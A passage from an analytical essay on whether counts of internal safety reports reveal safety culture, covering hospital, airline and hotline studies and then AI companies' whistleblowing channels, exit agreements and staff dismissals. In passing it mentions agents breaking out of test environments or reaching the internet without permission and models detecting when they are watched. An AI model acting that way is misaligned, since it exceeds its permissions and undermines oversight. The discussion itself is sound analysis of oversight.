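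So if a study of similar airlines found no link between reported incidents and crashes, that would be no reason to think incidents are unrelated to safety. And if it found that airlines with more reported incidents had fewer deaths, a couple of crashes might explain the whole result.

Including the world's most dangerous airlines would give a study more statistical power to compare crashes, since Reason put the gap between the worst and best airlines at a factor of 42. It would also make incident reports harder to compare, because those airlines have different regulators and different rules about what to report. A low incident rate at a badly run airline in a country with no confidential reporting system might mean only that pilots there have nowhere to send a report.

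Lesser harms, which happen often enough to count, are a more realistic outcome to study, for AI companies as well as airlines.

### Company hotlines and lawsuits

Outside medicine and aviation, researchers can compare companies' internal reporting with their lawsuits and fines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. They tested whether companies with more reports later faced more legal trouble, because they had more problems, or less, because managers could fix problems early. They found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

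*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier stage of the work, gives the size of the effect when the research covered just over 900 companies. The two researchers measured hotline use in three ways, including the number of reports.

| One standard deviation more use of the hotline | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
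|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The effect on lawsuits is modest. If a group of average companies faced 100 lawsuits over three years, a similar group with much busier hotlines would face about 93. The effect on settlements is larger, which would make sense if early warnings help managers stop small problems from becoming expensive.

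This is the largest study of the question at companies, and it supports the prediction, but it doesn't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance used them less. A well-run company might encourage its staff to speak up and also give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch adjusted for related differences between companies, but could only adjust for those they could measure.

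The causation might also run the other way, with the expectation of lawsuits reducing hotline use. The reports in the data came before the lawsuits, so the lawsuits themselves don't explain low reporting, but managers often know when legal trouble is likely. Stubben and Welch note that some may see a hotline as a liability because it creates written records that a court could demand. A company that expects to be sued might therefore discourage people from using its hotline.

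The data on internal reports came from NAVEX, the company that runs the hotlines. NAVEX has an interest in the result and promotes the research on its website under the title *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, which is a reason for caution, though there is no sign that it influenced the analysis. A more practical limitation is that every company in the study was a NAVEX client, so the results compare companies that use a hotline heavily with companies that have one and hardly use it. They can't show what happens at a company where people report mostly by chat.

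Many executive teams told NAVEX's researchers that their goal was zero reports. NAVEX points out that this is easy to achieve if employees don't know the hotline exists or don't feel comfortable using it.

The most serious problem is that lawsuits don't measure safety. More than half the reports (54.9%) concerned human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Early reports of harassment could plausibly prevent harassment lawsuits, and this alone might explain the whole effect. An unsafe engineering decision leads to a lawsuit only if it harms somebody who finds out about it and can prove who was responsible. The skipped biological weapons test that the engineer finds might never lead to a lawsuit, however dangerous it was to skip it.

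Studies of workplace injuries are closer to safety in this sense. Probst and colleagues found that workers reported a larger share of their injuries where the safety climate was better, and Tang and colleagues' survey of Chinese nurses supports this. The finding is stronger evidence about willingness to report than anything in the hotline data, because it concerns the share of injuries reported and not just the number of reports.

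### Comparing the results

Much of the disagreement between these studies seems to come from what they count. When all incidents are counted together, reports tend to be more common where staff describe an open culture, as in the English data, where 70% of reported incidents over the decade did no harm. Nearly everyone sees more harmless incidents than they report, so willingness to report can change the total a lot. Medication errors are a narrower category, and good nurses can prevent many of them, so it is less surprising that most studies of them found fewer where practice was better.

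Edmondson's eight units are an exception, since she also studied medication errors and found more where teams worked well together. The explanation also came after the results, and nobody designed these studies to test it. But if it is right, an AI company with an improving culture should receive more reports of odd or worrying model behaviour, while its reports of skipped tests eventually fall. The combined total could rise or fall.

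Safety culture is weakly correlated with actual report counts, even when the correlation is in the predicted direction. The strong correlations come mainly from studies that asked the same people about both culture and reporting.

| Study | Measure of reporting | Measure of culture or safety | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Reports of all incidents | Staff survey and risk-management ratings | More reports, better culture |
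| Howell and colleagues | Reports per 100 admissions | Staff say the trust encourages reporting | More reports, better culture (0.26) |
| Howell and colleagues | Reports per 100 admissions | Death rates, patients' ratings, legal claims | No significant link |
| El-Jardali and colleagues | Staff estimate of how often mistakes get reported | Feedback about errors | More reporting, better culture (0.38) |
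| El-Jardali and colleagues | Reports each person filed | Feedback about errors | Slightly more reports (odds ratio 1.17) |
| El-Jardali and colleagues | Reports each person filed | Quality of handoffs | Fewer reports, better handoffs (odds ratio 0.79) |
| St. Jude Children’s Research Hospital | Staff estimate of how likely a report is | Feedback about errors | More reporting, better culture |
| Vogus and Sutcliffe | Reported medication errors | Safety organizing | Fewer reports, better practice |
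| Vogus and Sutcliffe | Reported medication errors | Trust in the manager | More reports, more trust |
| Hofmann and Mark | Reported medication errors | Safety climate | Fewer reports, better climate |
| Chang and Mark | Reported medication errors | Learning climate | More reports where the climate was poor and registered nurses were few |
| Koike and colleagues | Reports per worker over 16 years | None apart from the reports | Reports rose, minor ones first |
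| Probst and colleagues | Share of injuries reported | Safety climate | Larger share reported, better climate |
| Stubben and Welch | Use of company hotlines | Later lawsuits, settlements and fines | More use, less legal trouble |

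## Secrecy agreements, fear of retaliation and what AI company staff report

An AI company may receive few safety reports because its staff are afraid, and Probst and colleagues' work on hidden injuries makes this plausible. But staff fear different things, and not all of these fears lower the count of internal reports. An engineer who is staying may avoid the hotline because she thinks her manager would guess who had called, which lowers the count. A researcher who is leaving may stay silent in public because criticising the company could cost her money, but this doesn't affect the count.

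### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign when he left that year. AIWI estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a post on the forum LessWrong that says OpenAI had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

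OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it in May 2024. The company said it would not take anyone's vested equity, and it told former staff that it was releasing most of them from the terms. Only five people had publicly confirmed their release, according to the LessWrong post. The others may well be free to speak too, because people who never planned to criticise OpenAI have little reason to announce that they can.

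In June 2024 a group of current and former staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. The signers asked AI companies to do four things:

- Stop using agreements or financial penalties to prevent criticism about risks.
- Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
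- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

The signers offered few specifics. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raises the possibility that agreements with their employers forbade the signers to say more. They may also have had little more to say. Outsiders couldn't tell which, so such agreements hurt even an innocent company, because nobody can take its former employees' silence as a good sign.

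In July insiders raised a further concern, that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before they took a problem to a regulator. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to investigate. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and a few months later it published its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

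### Whether the agreements affected internal reports

A non-disparagement agreement of this sort restricts what former staff say to outsiders. The disputed terms about regulators applied to current staff, but they also covered what staff said to outsiders. Neither would have stopped the engineer from writing to the compliance team about the missing biological weapons test. A ban on outside criticism might increase internal reports, because people with a concern would have nowhere else to take it.

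The agreements probably suppressed outside speech. After OpenAI dropped them, former staff could criticise the company at less risk. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief accusing the company of betraying its mission, Fortune reported.

The exit terms could also have reduced internal reports indirectly. An employee who learns that her company would take a leaver's equity over a critical remark may expect harsh treatment for criticism at work. This could only affect employees who knew about the policy, which The Information calls "under-the-radar". Most of any resulting fall in reports should therefore have come after the press coverage, just as OpenAI was abandoning the terms. Checking this would require the company's monthly counts from before and after May 2024, which it has not published.

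There are some signs that current staff were afraid, though not necessarily of the exit terms. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter all did so anonymously. Most of the named signers had already left the companies they were writing about, with exceptions such as Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. However, signing an open letter and publishing a paper are both forms of outside speech, and someone afraid to do either might still be willing to tell her manager about a problem.

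The most direct public evidence about an internal report comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 along with another safety researcher. The company alleged that they had leaked confidential information, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets from spies. He shared it with the board after a major security incident, and he says the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so.

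A memo to the board about security is an internal safety report, so if Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished someone for making one. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. One disputed case can't show how the company treats most reports, but colleagues who heard his version may have hesitated to write to the board.

Efforts to catch leakers could also discourage employees from raising concerns internally. According to AIWI's collection of cases, anonymous insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and see who had known the leaked facts. Companies have good reasons to look for leaks. But if the engineer asked about the missing test in a Slack channel and a journalist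 published the story a month later, her message would make her an obvious suspect, even if she had never spoken to the journalist. She might decide not to ask because of that risk.

### What a report can cost

Most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can fire them at any time for any lawful reason. Employees who lose their jobs also lose their unvested equity, the part of their stake they would have earned by staying. Transformer suggests that the prospect of losing this equity may deter people from speaking out.

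Even a small risk of being fired can matter when the sums are large. Suppose the engineer would forfeit $2 million and thinks there is a 2% chance that a report will get her fired. Her expected loss is $40,000, and she gains almost nothing personally by reporting. A nurse who earns $90,000 and has the same 2% chance of being fired and spending six months out of work has an expected loss of $900. The nurse may be less able to afford her loss, but the hospital studies probably understate how much money an AI researcher stands to lose.

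LawAI points out that California law protects employees who report violations of the law internally. The engineer would still have to show that any mistreatment happened because of her report, and winning in court might not restore her career. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at the carmaker Tesla and won two legal cases, but by AIWI's account he received about £10,000 in compensation and still can't find work.

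He may be unlucky rather than typical. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that whistleblowing hurt the career prospects of between 43% and 57% of the people they studied. AI safety researchers also work in an unusually small field. The three whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 had previously worked at Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research. If a researcher gets a reputation for causing trouble at one of these organisations, people at the others will probably hear about it. But safety researchers also have rare skills, and one who could quickly get a job at several of these organisations may be less afraid of retaliation than most employees.

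An anonymous hotline protects staff less when only a few people could have known about the problem. Any of a thousand people could have reported a faulty badge reader that lets strangers into the building, but perhaps only four could have noticed that nobody ran the biological weapons test on the released model. A manager who hears of an anonymous complaint about that test would have a one in four chance of guessing who made it, and could identify the engineer without guessing if the engineer had asked about the test at last week's meeting. Fear is therefore likely to suppress specialised concerns more than ordinary ones. A company's total number of reports could look healthy because it receives plenty about doors and laptops, even if it receives very few about its evaluations.

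### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says it fired them after "a thorough investigation" found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). According to ABC News, it also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not say what they were. It also did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini's *Controversy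 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026)).

The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they leaked a story to The Information about the difficulty of monitoring one of OpenAI's models, and believe that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Each of them also describes what happened:

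- **Korbak** says the company told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along.
- **Wang** says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account OpenAI gave her this access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked.
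- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their jobs required, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more strictly than it had a month earlier. Outsiders can't tell how far each side is right without the investigation's findings.

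The reporting rate depends on what the remaining staff believe. The researchers argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. This is the strongest argument in their letter, and it holds whether or not they were innocent. Reason's idea of a just culture requires people to know in advance what the company will punish. People who don't know will probably avoid anything that might be punished, including some useful conduct.

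Wang says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. She was promptly reporting her own mistake, as pilots do when they write to NASA. It isn't known whether OpenAI used this report against her, but a colleague who hears her version may conclude that it would have been wiser to close the email and say nothing.

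The dismissals may have had less effect on other internal reports. Korbak's and Balesni's disputes with OpenAI concern how they dealt with people outside the company, so staff might become more careful with outsiders but deal with one another as before. But Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

The letter is also evidence that OpenAI's culture used to be fairly open. The three write that until the previous week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Recently fired employees don't usually praise their employer, so their praise deserves some weight, although describing the past favorably also makes the change they complain of look worse.

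Monthly reporting data from before and after 1 October would help to show whether the dismissals discouraged reporting, but one month on each side wouldn't be enough. Suppose OpenAI received 40 safety reports in September and 30 in October. If reports arrive independently, two months would differ by that much about one time in four by chance alone. A fall from 240 reports in the six months before to 180 in the six months after would be much stronger evidence of a real decline, since chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

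Other changes at the time would also make the total hard to interpret. OpenAI had set up its procedure for flagging misaligned behaviour only in September, which should have increased reports just before the firings. Fear might also raise the count, if people who used to mention problems in chat began filing formal reports so they could prove they had followed the rules.

A breakdown of the reports would be more useful. If the firings frightened people, signed reports should fall more than anonymous ones, and reports from the safety team should fall more than those from, say, facilities staff. Reports that criticise a manager's decision should also fall more than reports of an agent misbehaving, because an agent can't retaliate.

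The company could also use its automated monitors as a check. Suppose staff had independently reported 30% of the agent incidents that the monitors flagged before October, but only 15% of those flagged afterwards. If the monitors and the staff's workload hadn't changed, this would be good evidence that people had become less willing to report, even if the number of incidents had also changed.

### What staff expect to happen

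AIWI interviewed current and former staff at the leading AI companies before it launched a July 2025 campaign urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One person expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Another didn't know much about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them.

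These answers are informative even though they come from only two people. Laws and company policies work best against punishments that leave a record, such as a dismissal, but an employee can't easily prove that a manager stopped inviting her to meetings because she made a report. The person who was uncomfortable asking about the procedure shows that fear of reporting can be hard to separate from not knowing how to report. On a questionnaire, they might have ticked "I don't know how to report", and a researcher would have blamed poor training.

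But AIWI did not state how many people it had interviewed or how it had chosen them. People who agree to talk to an organisation for whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common these expectations are. AIWI also said the reporting system at one or more of the companies seemed acceptable.

A larger survey could provide better evidence. AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous questionnaire for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare or rank the companies. Both choices probably make people more willing to answer honestly, but they also mean the published results won't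 show whether the companies with the most frightened staff have the lowest reporting rates.

Some staff stay silent because they expect nothing to change. AIWI's interviewees suspected that reporting would be ineffective as well as risky. In Beri and Baker's cases, whistleblowers often had to overcome social pressure, fear of retaliation and a lack of trust that anyone would act, each of which was present in 40% to 80% of cases. All of these whistleblowers reported anyway, so the study can't show how many other people stayed silent out of fear.

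People who distrust their company's channels may also go to the press. AIWI lists 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies disclosed concerns anonymously through journalists. In one case, from April 2025, people at OpenAI said the company had cut its safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. This closely resembles what the engineer found. If the people who knew about it told only a journalist, their concern never entered OpenAI's internal count.

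AIWI concludes that in all 16 cases, internal channels for the concern did not exist, were inadequate or were part of the problem. That may be true, but a list of press leaks will always make internal channels look bad because it leaves out concerns that were resolved internally. If an engineer's report to compliance gets the right test run the next day, the engineer has no reason to call a journalist.

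### The claim that 95% of retaliation victims reported internally first

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) states that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. This seems to show that internal reporting is dangerous, and the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, urges insiders to be cautious about internal channels for this reason.

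Without a base rate, the figure can't show that internal channels are more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 people report wrongdoing, 9,500 to their company first and 500 straight to a regulator. If 1% of each group suffers retaliation, 95 of the 100 victims will have reported internally first, even though doing so was no more dangerous than going straight to a regulator.

So the danger depends on what share of all reporters start inside. AIWI gives a figure for this too: in 2021, 75% of successful SEC cases came from people who had first reported internally. If 75% were the right base rate, internal reporting would look much riskier. Among victims there are 19 people who started inside for every one who didn't (95 to 5), compared with 3 to 1 among all reporters. Dividing 19 by 3 gives a risk about 6.3 times as high. The result changes quickly with the base rate:

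| Share of all reporters who start inside | Their risk of retaliation compared with other reporters |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

The 75% figure is probably too low to serve as the base rate. It covers only people whose information led to a successful SEC case. Someone whose company fixed the problem usually has no reason to contact the SEC, so the figure leaves out most successful internal reports. Including them would raise the share of people who report internally first and reduce the apparent danger.

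Internal reporting may still be somewhat riskier than going to a regulator, because a company can only retaliate against someone it can identify. It usually knows who complained to a manager, while a regulator can keep a tipster's name secret. That comparison matters to someone choosing between compliance and the SEC. But to predict how many people will report at all, a researcher needs to know the share of all internal reports that lead to retaliation, which the 95% figure doesn't measure.

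Beri and Baker calculated a retaliation rate of between 57% and 67%. However, their 30 cases, from 1978 to 2020, came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and a whistleblower whose company thanked her and fixed the problem is much less likely to become notable. Half of the 30 first reported internally, and more than 80% had reported externally by their last report. The most common type of wrongdoing was fraud.

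An engineer who reports that an agent kept retrying a failed command isn't accusing anyone of fraud and will probably be thanked. The rate of retaliation in cases like hers should be lower than 60%. But she may have read about the famous cases, and her willingness to report depends on the risk she perceives, even if the true risk is 1%.

### Staff who disagree in public

The main argument against blaming fear is that AI company staff criticise their industry openly and often. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune (2026)). Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. It is hard to imagine so many employees of an ordinary company signing a petition about the dangers of its main product.

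Employees whose bosses supported the statement took little risk in signing it, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios (2026).

Other examples are harder to dismiss. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after three years and warned that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached 100 million people. The same month Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that there was a nonzero chance AI could destroy humanity within ten years. Amodei, the company's chief executive, then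 published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, which suggests he was not trying to silence such talk.

OpenAI has public critics too. Its researcher Daniel Selsam warned in September that models were getting better at detecting when someone was watching them. Two days after the news of the October dismissals, David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, called its culture "broken" in an essay (iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026)). Safety objections also sometimes prevail at the company, which recently delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

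The dismissals did not silence everyone. In late November Axios published an article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), the article describes a split between researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI and whether people can keep control of it.

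This is good evidence that many AI researchers feel free to argue about the future of their field. It would be surprising if the same people were too frightened to report an agent breaking out of a test environment, so a low count of such reports at Anthropic or OpenAI probably has more to do with what staff notice, what they think is worth reporting and where they mention it than with fear. But Coxon and Robinson were leaving, and the people who post warnings under their own names are presumably the least frightened staff.

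Public dissent is also a poor guide to how willing staff are to make reports that accuse a colleague. A researcher who writes that AI might destroy humanity accuses no one in particular, and her colleagues may admire her for it. If the engineer reports that nobody ran the biological weapons test, she is accusing whoever approved the release, possibly the manager who decides on her next promotion.

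## Which reports reach a channel where they are counted

The engineer who discovers that the biological weapons test is missing may be unafraid to report it, yet her report may not add to her company's count of safety reports. Only some of the channels she could use record reports in a way that gets counted. Two companies with equally candid staff could therefore have very different counts if they set up their channels differently.

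### The missing test at Anthropic

Anthropic lists three main channels on its Transparency Hub, a public page about how the company works. An emergency alerting system handles incidents involving potentially harmful uses of the company's services. A general forum collects concerns and suggestions for improving safety. An anonymous line takes reports of potential violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The August 2025 version of the page listed the same three channels.

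Suppose the engineer works there. As far as she knows, nobody has misused the model, so the alerting system is the wrong place for her concern. She could write in the forum that the release checklist should require a new test for every revised model. The post would stay there, but it would be counted only if somebody sorted the reports in the forum from the ideas. The same facts would plainly be a report of a possible breach if she submitted them through the anonymous line.

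She could also ask in Slack, the company's chat system. Before Anthropic published its reporting policy, one of its employees wrote online that in practice they would post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate. Colleagues occasionally did this when they wanted to check something, and the employee was confident that Anthropic would welcome more serious reports too.

The employee also tried the formal reporting channel. They remembered that it existed but not the name of its shortcut, which they found by searching a list of links. The shortcut led to a short policy document and then to an anonymous reporting platform run by an outside company. The platform gives each reporter a password for exchanging messages later. Reports went by default to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anyone who distrusted that officer could go to the board instead,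 where the contact was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. When someone objected that this would be awkward for a complaint about the chief executive, the employee agreed and said they would suggest adding another board member.

This is one person's account, and someone who volunteers to defend their employer in public is probably happier there than most. But it describes someone who would raise a safety concern without hesitation, in a way that the formal count would not include.

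Which reports are counted also depends on the scope of the anonymous line. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53. Both the framework and the RSP cover biological weapons, but the framework also covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP currently sets no threshold. If the missing test had measured how well the model can hack, skipping it might have violated the legally binding framework but not the voluntary RSP. SB 53 requires an anonymous route for such a report, so Anthropic presumably has one, but a tally of RSP breaches would leave the report out.

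### The same test at OpenAI

OpenAI's January 2026 Raising Concerns Policy distinguishes AI safety concerns from misconduct. It lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP, as an AI safety concern. It lists intentional violations of AI safety policies, and any violation of AI safety law, as misconduct. The missing test is therefore a safety concern if somebody forgot it, but misconduct if a manager knowingly released the model without it. A lawyer might call even the forgotten test misconduct, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The engineer can't know what the manager knew, and she may not want to guess in writing.

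How the engineer labels her concern affects where she is likely to report it. OpenAI wants to hear about possible misconduct even from people who aren't sure it was misconduct, and they can tell their manager, Compliance, Legal, HR or the anonymous Integrity Line. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI recommends normal business channels, on the grounds that these problems take a lot of context to discuss, and asks staff to raise the ones that are "not being addressed through discussion and collaboration". Staff can also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time, but most people who read the policy will probably start with a conversation.

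If she goes to Compliance, that team tracks her concern, and it should enter the count. Compliance then works with experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may send the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation. If OpenAI ever published the number of investigations it had opened, that number might include the missing test if she had reported it as misconduct, but not if she had raised it as a safety concern.

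Other reports could be counted elsewhere. An engineer who saw an agent reach the internet without permission could use OpenAI's separate procedure for flagging misaligned behaviour. Contractors are supposed to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate", so some of these reports may appear only in the employer's records.

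### A count of failed conversations

If a company asks employees to report concerns that discussion hasn't settled, most of the reports it counts will be cases where discussion failed, and a better safety culture should produce fewer of those.

Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 100 concerns a year with their colleagues. At the first, managers listen, and discussion settles 90 of the concerns. Staff are comfortable going to Compliance and take 8 of the remaining 10 there. At the second company, discussion settles only 40. Staff are afraid of Compliance or think it's useless, so they take it just 12 of the remaining 60.

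| Invented company | Concerns raised | Settled by discussion | Left over | Escalated and counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good culture | 100 | 90 | 10 | 8 |
| Poor culture | 100 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

Staff at the first company are four times as likely to escalate an unsettled concern (80% against 20%), yet their company has a third fewer reports. If the second company improved until it resembled the first, its report count would fall, because it would have one-sixth as many unsettled concerns and its staff would be only four times as likely to escalate each one.

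Because of OpenAI's rule, outsiders could not compare its count, if they ever saw it, with the count at a company that logs each concern when somebody first mentions it. That isn't a reason for OpenAI to change the rule, because if staff sent every passing doubt to Compliance, the team would have trouble finding the serious ones. Airline investigators have a similar worry about over-reporting.

A low count under this rule can also mean that discussions ended because the people who raised problems gave up, rather than because someone fixed them. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith, with sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, the company says, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for a workplace where researchers often disagree, but some people who follow it will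 drop a correct concern.

### How the two policies compare

Anthropic published its own policy in December 2025. AIWI called it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. OpenAI's policy covers everything from harassment to unsafe models. The table lists the recipients at Anthropic that the employee described, and they may have changed since.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns | Anthropic: RSP breaches |
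|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Breaches of law or company policy, and workplace hazards | Risks of harm from OpenAI's models and products | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| **Recipient** | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal and others | Colleagues first, then Compliance | Responsible scaling officer or the board |
| **Anonymous route** | Integrity Line | Integrity Line | Outside reporting platform |

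OpenAI's deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge these within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them. The policy sets no deadline for AI safety concerns, and states only that Compliance will tell the person when its review is over. As the policy is written, someone who reports expenses fraud can expect a quicker answer than someone who reports that a model wasn't tested for biological weapons risks. This could lower later counts of safety reports, since people who hear nothing back have less reason to report again.

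OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who uses the Integrity Line anonymously, but it can still send that person questions. Anthropic's platform worked in a similar way, and its link was public, so staff could use it from home or after leaving the company. Former staff complicate a reporting rate because they can add to the number of reports without being included in the headcount.

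In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised policy, which it had released internally the month before. The revision adds reporting channels, which should bring in more reports. It also lets staff make informal inquiries about potential RSP violations, which could raise or lower the number of reports. An engineer who is unsure whether the policy requires a test might ask informally and never file a report, or she might learn that it does and file a report she would otherwise have been too unsure to make.

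The definition of a breach also changed when Anthropic rewrote the whole RSP in February 2026. An earlier revision, in October 2024, extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That may have been a good decision, but the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late would not have been a breach under the longer interval. Reports of late tests could therefore disappear without anyone testing sooner or becoming less afraid to report problems.

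### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. By the end of that year, Anthropic had published part of its own, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable on AI safety concerns.

The institute's overall grades in that index were C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C− for Google DeepMind, and D for both xAI and Meta. The grades cover much more than whistleblowing, so Anthropic could rank first while its whistleblowing policy was still private.

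Staff at the other three companies do have channels for reporting concerns. Google's parent and Meta are listed on American stock exchanges, so federal law requires them to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. SB 53 requires every large developer it covers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. Outsiders can't see whether a researcher at one of these companies is supposed to discuss a concern before reporting it, or who reads the report.

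Google's and Meta's size also makes a company-wide count of reports hard to interpret. At companies that use NAVEX's hotlines, more than half of all reports concern human resources. If Google combined its AI researchers' safety reports with the rest of its staff's complaints about managers or expenses claims, the total could double or halve and readers would still learn little about Google DeepMind.

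### The zero that Anthropic reported

One company, Anthropic, has disclosed a figure. In the summer of 2025, it wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe, and asked METR to review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

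The answer covers only one kind of risk under one policy, so it excludes late biological weapons tests and reports of other problems. Even a company with many breaches might have none in this category. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found four kinds of shortfall, only one of which specifically concerned tests of how well a model acts on its own. METR's account also doesn't include a period or number of staff, so a rate can't be calculated from it. If about one relevant event a year is normal, a year with no reports is only about twice as likely at a company that captures 10% of events as at one that captures 90%.

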